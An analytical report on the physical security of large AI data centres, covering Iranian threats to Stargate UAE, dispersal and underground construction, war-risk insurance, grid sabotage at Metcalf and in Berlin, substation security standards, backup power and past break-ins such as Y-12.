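Most reports put the cost of the first gigawatt at about $30 billion, but *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives the same sum for all 5 gigawatts. That would be $6 million per megawatt, about a third of what Sberbank budgeted per megawatt for its site in Balakovo, so $30 billion for the first gigawatt is more plausible.

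On April 3, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman, released a video that threatened Stargate UAE by name, according to The Next Web (2026). He said Iran would retaliate if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, and that the targets would include technology companies in the region that have American shareholders (quoted in w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*).

Iran has repeated such threats since. The October warning from its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, covered undersea cables and AI facilities as well as data centers, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). In late November he told CNN that attacks on American data centers in the region could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*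 points out that he gave no evidence and that about half the world's data center market will be in the United States by 2030. An attack could still put one campus out of service without causing a global crisis.

The UAE has therefore had strategic warning since April at the latest. Russian owners had only about six weeks, which was too little time to change a building, but the UAE has years to change the phases of the campus on which construction has not started.

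### What Reuters reported in September

On September 11, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in The Straits Times). Four of its six unnamed sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground, and the most sensitive, such as those with military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

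Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect cost and timing. The headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, presents the decision as made, but the article says the outlet had not confirmed the plan.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE. Neither company denied the report. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, had already said in May that the government was reviewing its data centers and would "harden what needs hardening" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). A review is therefore fairly certain to be under way, but the claim about a network of sites comes from anonymous sources.

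Construction has continued, and an executive of Khazna, G42's data center division, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement. Khazna promised the first 200 megawatts for the last quarter of 2026. According to EnterpriseAM, G42 and the Saudi company Humain have both announced plans to harden their sites, without giving details. The idea of building underground has also spread beyond AI, and Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai's new airport may put some of its facilities below the surface.

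### What the UAE would gain from several sites

Dispersal means spreading computing over several distant sites so that no single loss is decisive. A large campus is already spread out, which limits how much dispersal helps against a single drone. If every building drew 100 megawatts, a 5-gigawatt campus would need 50 buildings. On 26 square kilometers, they would stand about 700 meters apart on average, and a drone that destroyed one would remove 2 percent of the capacity.

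The greater danger on a campus is the failure of something that all 50 buildings share, such as the power supply, the data connection or the water. An attack on the surroundings can also force everyone to leave. Separate sites protect against these failures, but five data centers that depend on the same distant power plant can still fail together.

With N equal sites, the loss of one removes 1/N of the capacity. An owner who wants to keep the full load running after such a loss has to build N/(N − 1) times the capacity the load requires. For a load of 5 gigawatts:

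| Number of equal sites | Capacity lost with one site | Capacity needed to keep 5 GW after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | impossible |
| 2 | 50% | 10 GW |
| 5 | 20% | 6.25 GW |
| 10 | 10% | 5.6 GW |

The owner of the spare capacity can use it for work that can wait, such as experiments, and free it up when a site fails.

More sites also give the air defenses more places to cover. Suppose the UAE has ten short-range units to protect the project, and each can stop four drones in one attack. On a single campus they can stop 40 drones, but with two units at each of five sites, they can stop only eight at any one site. An attack by 20 drones would do no damage to the campus, but 12 would get through at one of the five sites. The dispersed project is more likely to lose a site, but it would lose a fifth of its capacity instead of all of it. Giving each of the five sites the same protection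 as the campus would take 50 units.

The UAE's size also limits how much protection dispersal can offer. Sites there can be at most a few hundred kilometers apart, and a drone that can cross the Gulf can reach any of them. Yandex lost three sites in four days even though it had dispersed its computing over a much larger country.

### What several sites cost

Andrea Zanon, a risk adviser, points out in The National that each additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Much of the extra cost comes from spares. For example, one large site that needs 20 chillers and keeps two spare would have 22. Five small sites that each need four chillers and keep two spare would have 30 in total, or 36 percent more for the same cooling.

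The number of guards also rises with the number of sites, because every site, however small, needs a manned gate and a control room. Staffing one post day and night, 168 hours a week, takes at least four guards working 40 hours each, and five once holidays and illness are counted.

Hardly anything else is duplicated. Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center, and splitting them among five sites doesn't make them more expensive.

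### Training across distant sites

Zanon also warns that splitting a cluster can reduce its training performance, because the chips work best close together. The loss depends on how much data the sites have to exchange and how often.

Distance causes a small delay. Light in a fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a message takes half a millisecond to reach a site 100 km away, compared with a few millionths of a second inside a building. The volume of data is the bigger problem. Suppose two sites each have a complete copy of a trillion-parameter model and have to combine their results after every training step. At two bytes per parameter, the results come to 2 terabytes, which take 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit connection. If computing a step takes 10 seconds, the exchange makes every step 17 times as long.

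The owner can install more fiber. With 100 times the bandwidth, the exchange takes 1.6 seconds and slows training by 16 percent. The other remedy is to exchange results less often:

time per step = computing time + exchange time ÷ steps between exchanges

If the sites train separately for 500 steps before combining their copies of the model, the original 100-gigabit connection adds only 0.32 seconds per step, or about 3 percent. But the copies diverge, and the combined model may learn less from the same computation.

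Google DeepMind introduced a well-known method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. In 2025, its researchers found that DiLoCo kept working well as they made the models larger, and that with careful tuning it could do better than ordinary training. Their models had at most about 10 billion parameters, though, so the result is weaker evidence for models a hundred times that size. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network that connects its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they can work on the same training job. Microsoft can pay for enough fiber, and it evidently considers the loss in speed acceptable.

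With infrequent exchange, the other sites still have complete copies of the model and can continue if one fails. In the example, they lose only the failed site's work since the last exchange, which is at most 5,000 seconds (about 83 minutes). A draft of SL5, a security standard meant to withstand the most capable states, would rule this out because it requires a model's weights (its parameters) to stay in one facility.

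Dispersing the campus across a network of sites is much less of a drawback for running finished models than for a single enormous training run, because the copies of a model do not have to exchange results. The campus may do a great deal of this work. Al Otaiba has said that it could serve roughly half the world's population.

### What rock protects, and what stays at the surface

Drones like those that hit Amazon's buildings explode on or near the surface, so a few meters of rock or reinforced concrete should keep the blast and fragments away from the chips. Ballistic missiles carry more explosive and arrive much faster, and some weapons are built to penetrate the surface before they explode. Protecting the chips from these weapons requires far more depth.

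For explosions of the same kind, engineers use a rule of thumb in which the distance needed for equal protection grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass:

depth needed ∝ ∛(mass of explosive)

Eight times as much explosive therefore requires only twice the depth. The rule doesn't include the distance a weapon penetrates before it explodes, which has to be added to the depth, or account for the condition of the rock. Hard, solid rock resists penetration but carries shock well, and a shock can break pieces off a tunnel's ceiling or shake the racks, so builders line the tunnel and put the equipment on springs.

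Most of the UAE is flat desert, where burying a data center means digging a pit, putting up a strong structure and covering it. In the mountains of the north and northeast, a builder can tunnel in from the side and reach depth without digging down, but then has to run power lines and fiber to the mountain.

An underground data center still depends on the surface. Power arrives through a substation, and Ukraine's concrete shelters are a proven model for protecting it. Diesel generators need air and an outlet for their exhaust. Staff and replacement parts need more than one entrance, so that a collapse doesn't trap people. Removing heat is again the hardest part, because air cooling needs very large openings.

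Water makes burial possible because it carries far more heat than the same volume of air:

water flow = heat ÷ (4.2 million joules per cubic meter per degree × warming in degrees)

Removing 200 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes a flow of about 4.8 cubic meters per second. At 2 meters per second, that flow fits through a pipe less than 2 meters wide, with a second pipe for the return. The chips can therefore sit deep inside the rock, but the water has to release its heat, usually through coolers in the open air. Khazna mainly uses air-based cooling, in a country where summer temperatures exceed 45 degrees, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE prepares AI data centers for heavy rains, extreme heat* (2026). Khazna is adding liquid cooling at the chips in its AI halls, which makes the heat easier to pipe out but still requires coolers.

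If an attack destroyed the coolers, the chips would have to stop within minutes. An underground tank of cold water could extend that time. It would have to hold about 2,900 cubic meters, a little more than an Olympic swimming pool, to absorb 200 megawatts of heat for ten minutes. Ten minutes might be long enough to save the state of a training run and shut down in an orderly way. The owner would still lose weeks or months of operation, but the chips would be intact, and coolers are much easier to replace.

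Companies operate data centers in former mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. The internet provider Bahnhof runs one called Pionen in a former civil-defense bunker in Stockholm, under about 30 meters of granite. Green Mountain runs another in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger, Norway, and cools it with cold water from a fjord. These sites show that servers can run reliably inside rock, but they are far smaller than a gigawatt, and the UAE has no fjords to supply cold water.

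### What it costs to build underground

The most detailed public estimate comes from Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells space in bunkers. He told Jones that a new underground data center built to withstand nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as one above ground. At that price, a 100,000-square-foot center would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers. The cheapest project his firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. Reusing a bunker can cost less than building a new data center above ground, but few bunkers are large enough for an AI cluster.

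Hall has an interest in making bunkers look practical, so he has little reason to exaggerate their price. But most of his clients want something smaller than an average data center, and none of his figures come from a project in the Gulf. Kommersant's sources in Russia expected a smaller premium, about 40 percent, perhaps because they were considering a less heavily protected building.

If a 1-gigawatt cluster needs 5 million square feet, Hall's extra $1,000 per square foot for burial would add $5 billion, and a 40 percent premium on a surface price of $1,000 per square foot would add $2 billion. These amounts are large relative to the cost of the building but much smaller relative to the cost of the chips inside it. They would add between 7 and 17 percent to the cost of a $30 billion project.

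The delay from building underground may matter more than the added expense. Hall estimates that an underground facility would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for one on the surface. Khazna needed about a year to enclose its first two buildings. According to The National, the UAE can get advanced American chips without individual licenses only until about April 2027, so an underground hall begun now would open under export rules that nobody can predict. The UAE could reduce the delay by building the next halls on the surface, with strong roofs, while it digs for the most sensitive ones.

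### War-risk insurance

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, and so do many terrorism policies. Owners in the Gulf have to buy separate war cover, which many had dropped before 2026 to save money.

Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said that a $100 million policy cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in early April, a rise from 0.25 to 5 percent of the insured sum (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). At about the same time, an S&P analyst gave a range of 6 to 8 percent for Gulf real estate (Hindustan Times, *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*). The reinsurance broker Howden Re found that prices had risen four to six times or more, with some quotes as high as 10 percent (Insurance Business, *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes*). Brokers earn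 money by arranging this cover, but the S&P analyst does not sell it, and his figures are no lower than theirs.

War insurance was still expensive in December. *Μέση Ανατολή*, an article in the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), summarizes a Financial Times report on two data centers in Saudi Arabia that Google uses. When the owner was refinancing them, the main lender, the French bank Natixis, asked it to buy war insurance. The premium was several percent of the insured value, up from less than 1 percent before the war. Natixis also wanted Google's parent company, Alphabet, to accept a broader clause on events outside the parties' control, but Alphabet refused. A lender can thus make an owner building in the region pay for insurance even if the owner would rather take the risk.

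Available cover has fallen as sharply as prices have risen. Peiser said that a developer could once get up to $3 billion of cover for a single data center, but in April could get only about $100 million, or 0.3 percent of the cost of Stargate UAE. A broker at WTW told the Financial Times that developers now struggle to get more than $50 million of cover for a project that could have got $250 million last year. The owners of a $30 billion cluster therefore have to bear almost all the risk themselves, whatever premium they are willing to pay.

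Dispersal may increase insurance cover a little, because insurers set a limit for each property. Five sites with $100 million of cover each would have $500 million in total, still less than 2 percent of the value. Insurers also limit their total exposure to a single attack or war, so they may not offer five full policies to the same owner.

### A safer country

A company can avoid most of these costs by building where Iranian drones cannot reach. Insurance prices give a rough idea of what that is worth. Covering all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion a year at a rate of 5 percent, if anyone sold that much cover, compared with $75 million at the prewar rate of 0.25 percent. The difference of about $1.4 billion a year probably overstates the expected damage, because the price also reflects how few insurers are still selling.

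By this measure, cheap electricity alone does not justify building in the Gulf. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so if the UAE's power were 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than elsewhere, the saving would be about $260 million a year, less than a fifth of the difference in insurance costs. Burying the cluster for $2 billion to $5 billion looks better. It would pay for itself in about one and a half to three and a half years if it removed all the risk. The coolers and the power supply would remain exposed, but burial would protect the chips, which are worth the most.

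The stronger argument for the UAE is speed. In the United States, projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, and a new AI campus can wait years for one. State-backed companies in the UAE plan the power plants, power lines and much of the demand together. One of their projects combines solar panels and batteries to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, for $6.1 billion. A company that expects each year of delay to cost more than $1.4 billion may reasonably accept the risk.

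Few companies have left so far. Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has continued, according to EnterpriseAM, and in September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030. The consultant Tahir Gok told the outlet that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new commitments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI data centers in the Gulf even before the war, argues that the cost of hardening makes the economics more uncertain. Egypt hopes to attract some of the business, but two Egyptian investors have committed only $400 million, enough for about 13 megawatts at Stargate UAE's price.

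A foreign site is only a partial substitute for the UAE's government, which wants computing power under its own control. It has already agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for access to American chips. Those data centers are out of reach of Iran's drones, but they are subject to U.S. law.

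## Sabotage of the power supply: Metcalf 2013 and Berlin 2026

Even a data center far from Iran depends on substations and cables that usually belong to a utility and are outside the control of its own guards. Saboteurs attacked such equipment in California in 2013 and in Berlin in January 2026. No customer lost power in California, but tens of thousands of households in Berlin lost it for days, mainly because the surrounding grid had less spare capacity.

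### Metcalf, April 2013

Metcalf is a large Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation near San Jose that delivers power to Silicon Valley. On the night of April 16, 2013, attackers disabled most of its transformers, and five years later the police had not caught them. The times below come from *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security* (Fugere 2014), a presentation by an engineer at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's utility regulator.

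| Time | Event | Minutes since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| 12:58 a.m. | AT&T loses a fiber line near the substation | 0 |
| 1:07 a.m. | A second company, Level 3, loses a line | 9 |
| 1:37 a.m. | Alarm at the substation fence | 39 |
| 1:38 a.m. | First alarm from the transformers | 40 |
| 1:41 a.m. | 911 call | 43 |
| 1:51 a.m. | Police arrive | 53 |

Smith (2014), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the attack lasted 19 minutes and that the attackers left a minute before the police arrived. If so, the attack began at about 1:31, six minutes before the fence alarm. Another version of the regulator's slides, CPUC's *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), puts the 911 call at 1:30, which fits Smith's account better but would mean that the police took 21 minutes to arrive instead of 10. Either way, the fence alarm came after the critical detection point.

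The only early signs were the two lost phone lines, detected by companies that did not guard the substation. Tellus Venture's *When communications go down, communications companies fail to communicate* recounts that neither AT&T nor Level 3 knew what or where the fault was, so they alerted nobody. A patrol sent at 1:07 that took the same ten minutes would have arrived at 1:17, about 15 minutes before the attack began.

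The police cannot drive out for every lost phone line, but two lines lost in the same place are a much stronger sign of an attack than one. If each line failed independently once a year on average, both would fail within nine minutes of each other about once in 29,000 years. Accidental pairs are more common than that because a single digging accident can damage two neighboring lines, but they are still rare enough to justify a phone call. Somebody has to receive both companies' alarms to notice the pair. After the attack, the regulator listed coordination with communication companies among its long-term measures. A data center can notice lost lines more easily than a substation, because its network staff know within seconds when a line goes dead and can tell the guards.

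Cho (2013), in *Incident Investigation Report*, put the damage at $15.4 million. Ten of the 11 transformers in the 500-kilovolt yard were damaged, and PG&E switched off all 11 to prevent further damage. Fugere counted another seven damaged transformers in the 230-kilovolt yard and reported that a total of 52,000 gallons (about 197,000 liters) of oil had leaked. Repairs took 27 days.

Cho also concluded that PG&E had broken no state rule. In August 2014, sixteen months after the attack, burglars spent more than four hours at the same site and stole equipment worth about $40,000. *Security and Resilience for California Electric Distribution Infrastructure* (Battis, Kurtovich and O'Donnell, 2018) reports that the regulator's investigators found gaps in training and security measures.

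### Why customers in California kept their power

Grid operators rerouted electricity around Metcalf and asked power plants in Silicon Valley to produce more. They also asked residents and businesses to save electricity because the damage had reduced how much the high-voltage lines could bring into the area, Power Magazine reported that week.

A transmission grid is a mesh, and planners normally design it so that any one large component can fail without customers losing power. The attackers at Metcalf disabled far more than one component. The hour probably helped the grid cope, since demand is low before 2 a.m. in April and the other lines and plants had spare capacity. On a hot August afternoon, the same damage might have forced the operators to cut off some customers.

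A large AI campus in the area would also have made the rerouting harder. If the remaining lines have 300 megawatts of spare capacity, they can supply several ordinary data centers but not a one-gigawatt campus. Grid operators would then have to ask the campus's owner to reduce its load, and the owner would have to decide within minutes which work to stop.

### Berlin, January 2026

Early on Saturday, January 3, arson destroyed high-voltage cables in southwest Berlin. About 45,000 households (roughly 100,000 people) lost power in freezing weather, along with more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. The remaining connections could not carry the load of the affected districts, so the grid operator could not route power around the damage as grid operators in California had done in 2013.

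DW (2026) called the attack carefully planned. Two-thirds of the households were still without power on Monday, and about 24,700 were on Tuesday. The operator had aimed to restore power to everyone by Thursday afternoon, but it completed a temporary repair on Wednesday, January 7, and began reconnecting customers at 11 a.m. The outage lasted roughly 100 hours and was the city's longest since the Second World War, according to TRT World's *Power returns to Berlin after historic blackout, longest since World War II* (2026).

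A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility in a statement of about 2,500 words, which the police judged credible. One of its stated reasons was the "insatiable" energy demand of AI and other digital technologies, and it described the sabotage as self-defense against the destruction of the planet, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026). Transformers Magazine's *Militants claim arson attack on Berlin grid* reports that the group also criticized the use of fossil fuels and said it had targeted some of the city's wealthiest districts.

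Residents of cold apartments and care homes suffered most, not AI companies. Someone who objects to data centers may attack a part of the grid that no data center uses, so AI companies' neighbors can face a risk that the companies' own fences don't reduce. A data center can also lose power in an attack unrelated to it.

### The American standard, CIP-014

When Metcalf was attacked, no federal standard required American utilities to protect their substations against physical attack. In March 2014, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that writes the grid's reliability standards, to draft one. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, that November, and owners had to begin complying in October 2015.

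The standard applies to companies that own high-voltage transmission equipment. It selects substations in two steps. In the first, every substation that operates at 500 kilovolts or more becomes a candidate. A substation between 200 and 499 kilovolts becomes a candidate if it connects to at least three others and its lines score more than 3,000 points in total. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts scores 700 points and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts scores 1,300, so five 230-kilovolt lines exceed the threshold (3,500 points) but four do not (2,800).

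In the second step, the owner assesses which candidates are critical. A substation is critical if its loss could make the grid unstable, split it into separate parts or set off a chain of failures. Only these substations and their control centers need protection under the standard. Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) summarizes the six requirements:

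- R1: The owner assesses the risk and lists its critical substations.
- R2: An independent party checks that assessment.
- R3: If another company operates a critical substation, the owner notifies it.
- R4: Owners and operators assess the threats to each critical site and its vulnerabilities.
- R5: They write a security plan and carry it out.
- R6: An independent party reviews the threat assessment and the plan.

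By February 2018, NERC had audited about 45 percent of the companies with critical substations and reported no serious violations. It keeps the detailed findings confidential for security reasons, so outsiders cannot judge how good the plans are.

Critics object first to how little the standard covers. In September 2016, an attack on a 69-kilovolt substation in Utah, far below the standard's voltage threshold, left 13,000 customers without power for up to eight hours. Battis (2019) explains in *Physical Security of Electric Distribution Assets* that California became the first state to write rules for smaller, local substations in January 2019. Utilities there had 30 months to submit security plans for the local sites they considered critical.

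*Physical Security* (2019), by the campaign group Secure the Grid, calls CIP-014 "a joke" and complains that the industry writes its own rules. The complaint is only partly fair, because FERC ordered the standard and has to approve it. But the standard lets each owner choose between walls, cameras or guards, and industry representatives at a FERC-NERC conference opposed mandatory minimum measures, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*.

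After further attacks on substations in late 2022, FERC told NERC to review the standard. NERC found that owners assessed risk inconsistently but concluded that the standard's coverage was still appropriate. Its board adopted a revised version, CIP-014-4, on June 17, 2026, and NERC asked for approval on July 28, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by Ontario's grid operator, IESO. The revision is meant to make the assessments more consistent but does not extend the standard to more kinds of substations.

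Battis, Kurtovich and O'Donnell defend the narrow coverage, at least for local substations. They point out that most incidents there are thefts and vandalism, and that the operator can usually supply customers from a neighboring substation and complete repairs within a day. Protecting every site as heavily as a critical one would be expensive and prevent little.

This argument works for a neighborhood but not for a large AI campus. A neighboring substation may have 20 megawatts to spare for a few thousand homes, but it is very unlikely to have 1,000 for a campus. And because CIP-014 protects the stability of the grid, a substation that a data center cannot do without may not count as critical if the grid would stay stable without it. The data center's owner therefore has to ask the utility whether the substations that feed the site are on its critical list and, if they are not, negotiate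 protection by contract.

### Germany's law on critical infrastructure

Germany was already working on a critical infrastructure law, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, when the Berlin cables burned. The EU had required member states to adopt rules on the resilience of critical infrastructure by October 2024, and the European Commission had begun proceedings against Germany for missing the deadline, according to Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association. The Bundestag passed the law on January 29, 2026, less than four weeks after the attack, and it came into force on March 17. Schmidt (2026) describes it as the first German law to set minimum standards for physical protection across all sectors.

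The law requires operators of critical facilities in ten sectors to register, according to *KRITIS Umbrella Act now in effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026). They must also assess their risks, including sabotage by foreign states, take protective measures and report incidents. Unlike CIP-014, the law covers accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. Operators who violate it can be fined.

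As a rule, a facility counts as critical if it serves at least 500,000 people. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the federal states, wanted to lower this threshold to 150,000 and regretted that much essential infrastructure, especially in rural areas, remains uncovered. The Berlin attack cut off about 100,000 people, fewer than either threshold. The law still covers the operator of Berlin's grid because the whole grid serves several million people, but it may not cover a small town's grid with equally vulnerable cables. The states can add further facilities themselves.

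Digital infrastructure is one of the sectors on the list, but the underlying EU directive exempts it from most physical resilience duties because a separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies to the same companies. German data centers may therefore benefit more from the law's requirements for their electricity suppliers than from its requirements for data centers. Table.Media's *Kritis Umbrella Law* (2026) criticizes the law for barely addressing drones.

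The Berlin attack also started a debate about publishing infrastructure data. In a resolution passed with the law, the Bundestag (2026) called for a review of the rules that require operators to publish details of their infrastructure. Less disclosure could make attacks harder to plan, but builders who don't know where cables run will damage more of them by accident.

### What carries a data center through an outage

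A data center's batteries need to last only until its diesel generators start. This normally takes less than a minute, but owners allow several minutes in case the first attempt fails. To run a 100-megawatt data center for five minutes, the batteries must hold about 8.3 megawatt-hours. The cooling also needs backup power.

Generators can run for as long as fuel arrives. A large diesel generator burns about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 100 megawatts takes about 25,000 liters an hour. The table applies this rate to three real interruptions, assuming that the data center has no other power supply and that a tanker truck holds 30,000 liters.

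| Interruption | Length | Diesel for 100 MW | Tanker trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah outage, 2016 | 8 hours | 200,000 liters | 7 |
| Berlin outage, 2026 | 100 hours | 2.5 million liters | 83 |
| Repairs at Metcalf, 2013 | 27 days | 16.2 million liters | 540 |

If the site's tanks held enough diesel for 48 hours, they would easily cover the Utah outage, but an outage as long as Berlin's would require another 43 or 44 truckloads while hospitals and care homes were also looking for diesel. In Berlin, the army helped refuel emergency generators, according to DW. A one-gigawatt campus would need 200 trucks a day, or about one every seven minutes, which is hard to organize even with a fuel contract.

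The owner can stretch the fuel by switching off work that can wait. If training stops and the site needs only 20 megawatts to keep serving users, the same 48-hour tanks last ten days. Some owners save money by leaving the training chips without generators, since a paused training run can resume from a checkpoint. That is reasonable for an outage of a few hours but becomes expensive if the outage lasts weeks.

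An on-site power plant avoids the need for fuel trucks. Several small units are safer than one large one, because twelve 100-megawatt units can power a one-gigawatt campus even with two out of service. But most such plants burn natural gas from a pipeline that is also outside the fence, so the site has replaced one external supply with another unless it keeps its grid connection as well. Turbines that can switch to stored liquid fuel give some protection if the pipeline fails, though at this size the tanks empty quickly.

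The owner can also pay for a second grid feed. If each feed is out for an average of nine hours a year, at unrelated times, both will be out at once for only about half a minute a year. This requires feeds that come from different substations, take different routes and can each carry the full load. If they share a substation further upstream or run through the same trench, one attack can stop both.

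### How long a new transformer takes

A spare feed or a generator gives time for repairs, and the slowest item to replace is usually a large transformer. In the second quarter of 2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited by Power Magazine. Switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits, took 44 weeks. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* put the average transformer wait in 2021 at about 50 weeks. In May 2026, pv magazine USA (2026) quoted PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

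Demand for substation transformers in the United States rose 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, partly because of data centers, and factories could not keep up.

PG&E needed only 27 days to restore the Metcalf substation because it could repair the damaged transformers. Ordering new ones would have taken about 33 times as long at today's average delivery time. A transformer that leaks oil may be repairable if it shuts down in time, but one that burns has to be replaced. Automatic shutdown, fire walls between the units and concrete shelters like those in Ukraine reduce the risk of having to replace a transformer.

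Keeping a spare is cheap by comparison. A $30 billion AI campus might have five large transformers, four of which can carry the full load. Losing one would not reduce capacity, but losing two would cut it by a quarter. If the campus loses its value evenly over five years, leaving a quarter of it idle for 128 weeks wastes about $3.7 billion. A large transformer costs perhaps $10 million, so buying a spare pays off even if the chance of needing it during the life of the campus is only 0.3 percent.

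A spare transformer has to match the site's voltages and connections, and it should stand far enough from the others that one fire cannot destroy them all. Moving and connecting a machine that weighs a few hundred tons still takes weeks. If the utility owns the substation, it also has to agree to store and install the spare. Several owners with the same type of transformer could share one spare to save money, but if an attack destroyed transformers at two of their sites, the spare could replace only one.

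### The 2021 plot against an Amazon data center

The FBI needed none of this equipment in 2021 to stop Seth Pendley, a man from Wichita Falls, Texas, who planned to bomb an Amazon data center in Virginia. Pendley had boasted on a militia forum that he had gone to Washington for the Capitol riot of January 6. According to the Dallas Observer's *Wichita Falls Militia Supporter Pleads Guilty*, a reader passed his posts on, and the tip reached the FBI. The same month, Pendley told a confidential source about his plan, as he later admitted in court papers quoted by CBS News.

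On April 8, an undercover FBI employee in Fort Worth gave him a fake explosive device, and agents arrested him after he loaded it into his car, according to Star-Telegram's *Jan. 6 riot participant from Texas sentenced*. He was almost 2,000 km from the data center. He pleaded guilty in June and was sentenced to ten years (U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*).

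The FBI had nine to fourteen weeks between the disclosure and the arrest, while the police at Metcalf had ten minutes, or perhaps 21, from the 911 call. The longer period let investigators choose when and where to stop the plot, and nobody at the data center had to detect or delay an attack.

This kind of warning depends on the plotter revealing the plan, though. Pendley talked to strangers about his and tried to obtain explosives from one of them. The people who attacked Metcalf evidently kept quiet, and the public heard from Vulkangruppe only after the blackout had begun. The arrest also doesn't prove that Pendley could have carried out his plan, since he never had a working device.

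An owner cannot investigate militia forums the way the FBI can, but can make it easy for staff, contractors and neighbors to report a threat, and can agree in advance with the police on whom to call. If a threat concerns the data center's power supply, the owner also has to warn the utility, whose staff can lock the gates, send guards and prepare to reroute the power. American utilities already exchange reports of threats and attacks through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which NERC operates.

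## Intruders and insiders: the Y-12 break-in and the draft SL5 standard

The FBI stopped Pendley almost 2,000 km from the data center he wanted to bomb. In July 2012, three protesters walked up to the wall of a far better guarded building, the store for highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns Y-12, and contractors ran and guarded it for the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Y-12 had a security budget of about $150 million that year and a long-standing reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the country, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

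### From the fences to the wall

Early on July 28, the protesters cut through three fences, defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli, whom prosecutors charged with trespassing and property destruction. No guard saw them in person until they had cut all three fences.

Several alarms had gone off by then, and the guards knew about them at once. One guard, at a post inside the building right beside where the protesters came in, checked with a movable camera, although the rules required a fixed one. The camera showed the protesters, but the guard missed them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking out of the window or gun port. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance, because crews often turned up at night without warning.

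Detection also had gaps. A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months. A second feature, which the inspector general does not identify, was not working either. Nobody knew for how long, because the regular tests checked only whether a signal arrived. If that feature had been working, the guards would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone.

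The response was slow and careless. Nobody sent a guard promptly, and the first guard to arrive stayed in the patrol car to answer a supervisor's phone call, noticing the protesters only when they came up to the car and surrendered. The guard then let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor finally took control, and a lieutenant locked down the protected area.

NNSA had also dropped plans for an additional barrier before the building was finished in 2008. One official thought the building was strong enough without it, while others said the decision was made to save money. The guard company had stopped its nightly interior patrols when NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget.

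The inspector general's published account has no minute-by-minute timeline, so it does not show whether a prompt response would have arrived before the protesters reached the wall. The uranium was still behind that wall when they surrendered. A data center would be worse off in the same situation, because much of its cooling and electrical equipment stands outside the building.

### False alarms and broken cameras

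A DOE review in May 2012, two months before the break-in, had found that Y-12's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but noted that the review covered only the alarm system. An alarm counts as detection only once someone has correctly assessed its cause, which the guards at Y-12 failed to do.

A senior NNSA security official thought that false alarms had helped make the guards complacent. Suppose, for example, that a perimeter has 100 zones with two sensors each, and every sensor gives one false alarm a day. The control room then receives 200 false alarms a day, or one about every seven minutes. If a real intruder comes once in ten years, there are about 730,000 false alarms for each real one, and a guard who dismisses every alarm without looking will probably never miss an intruder in his entire career.

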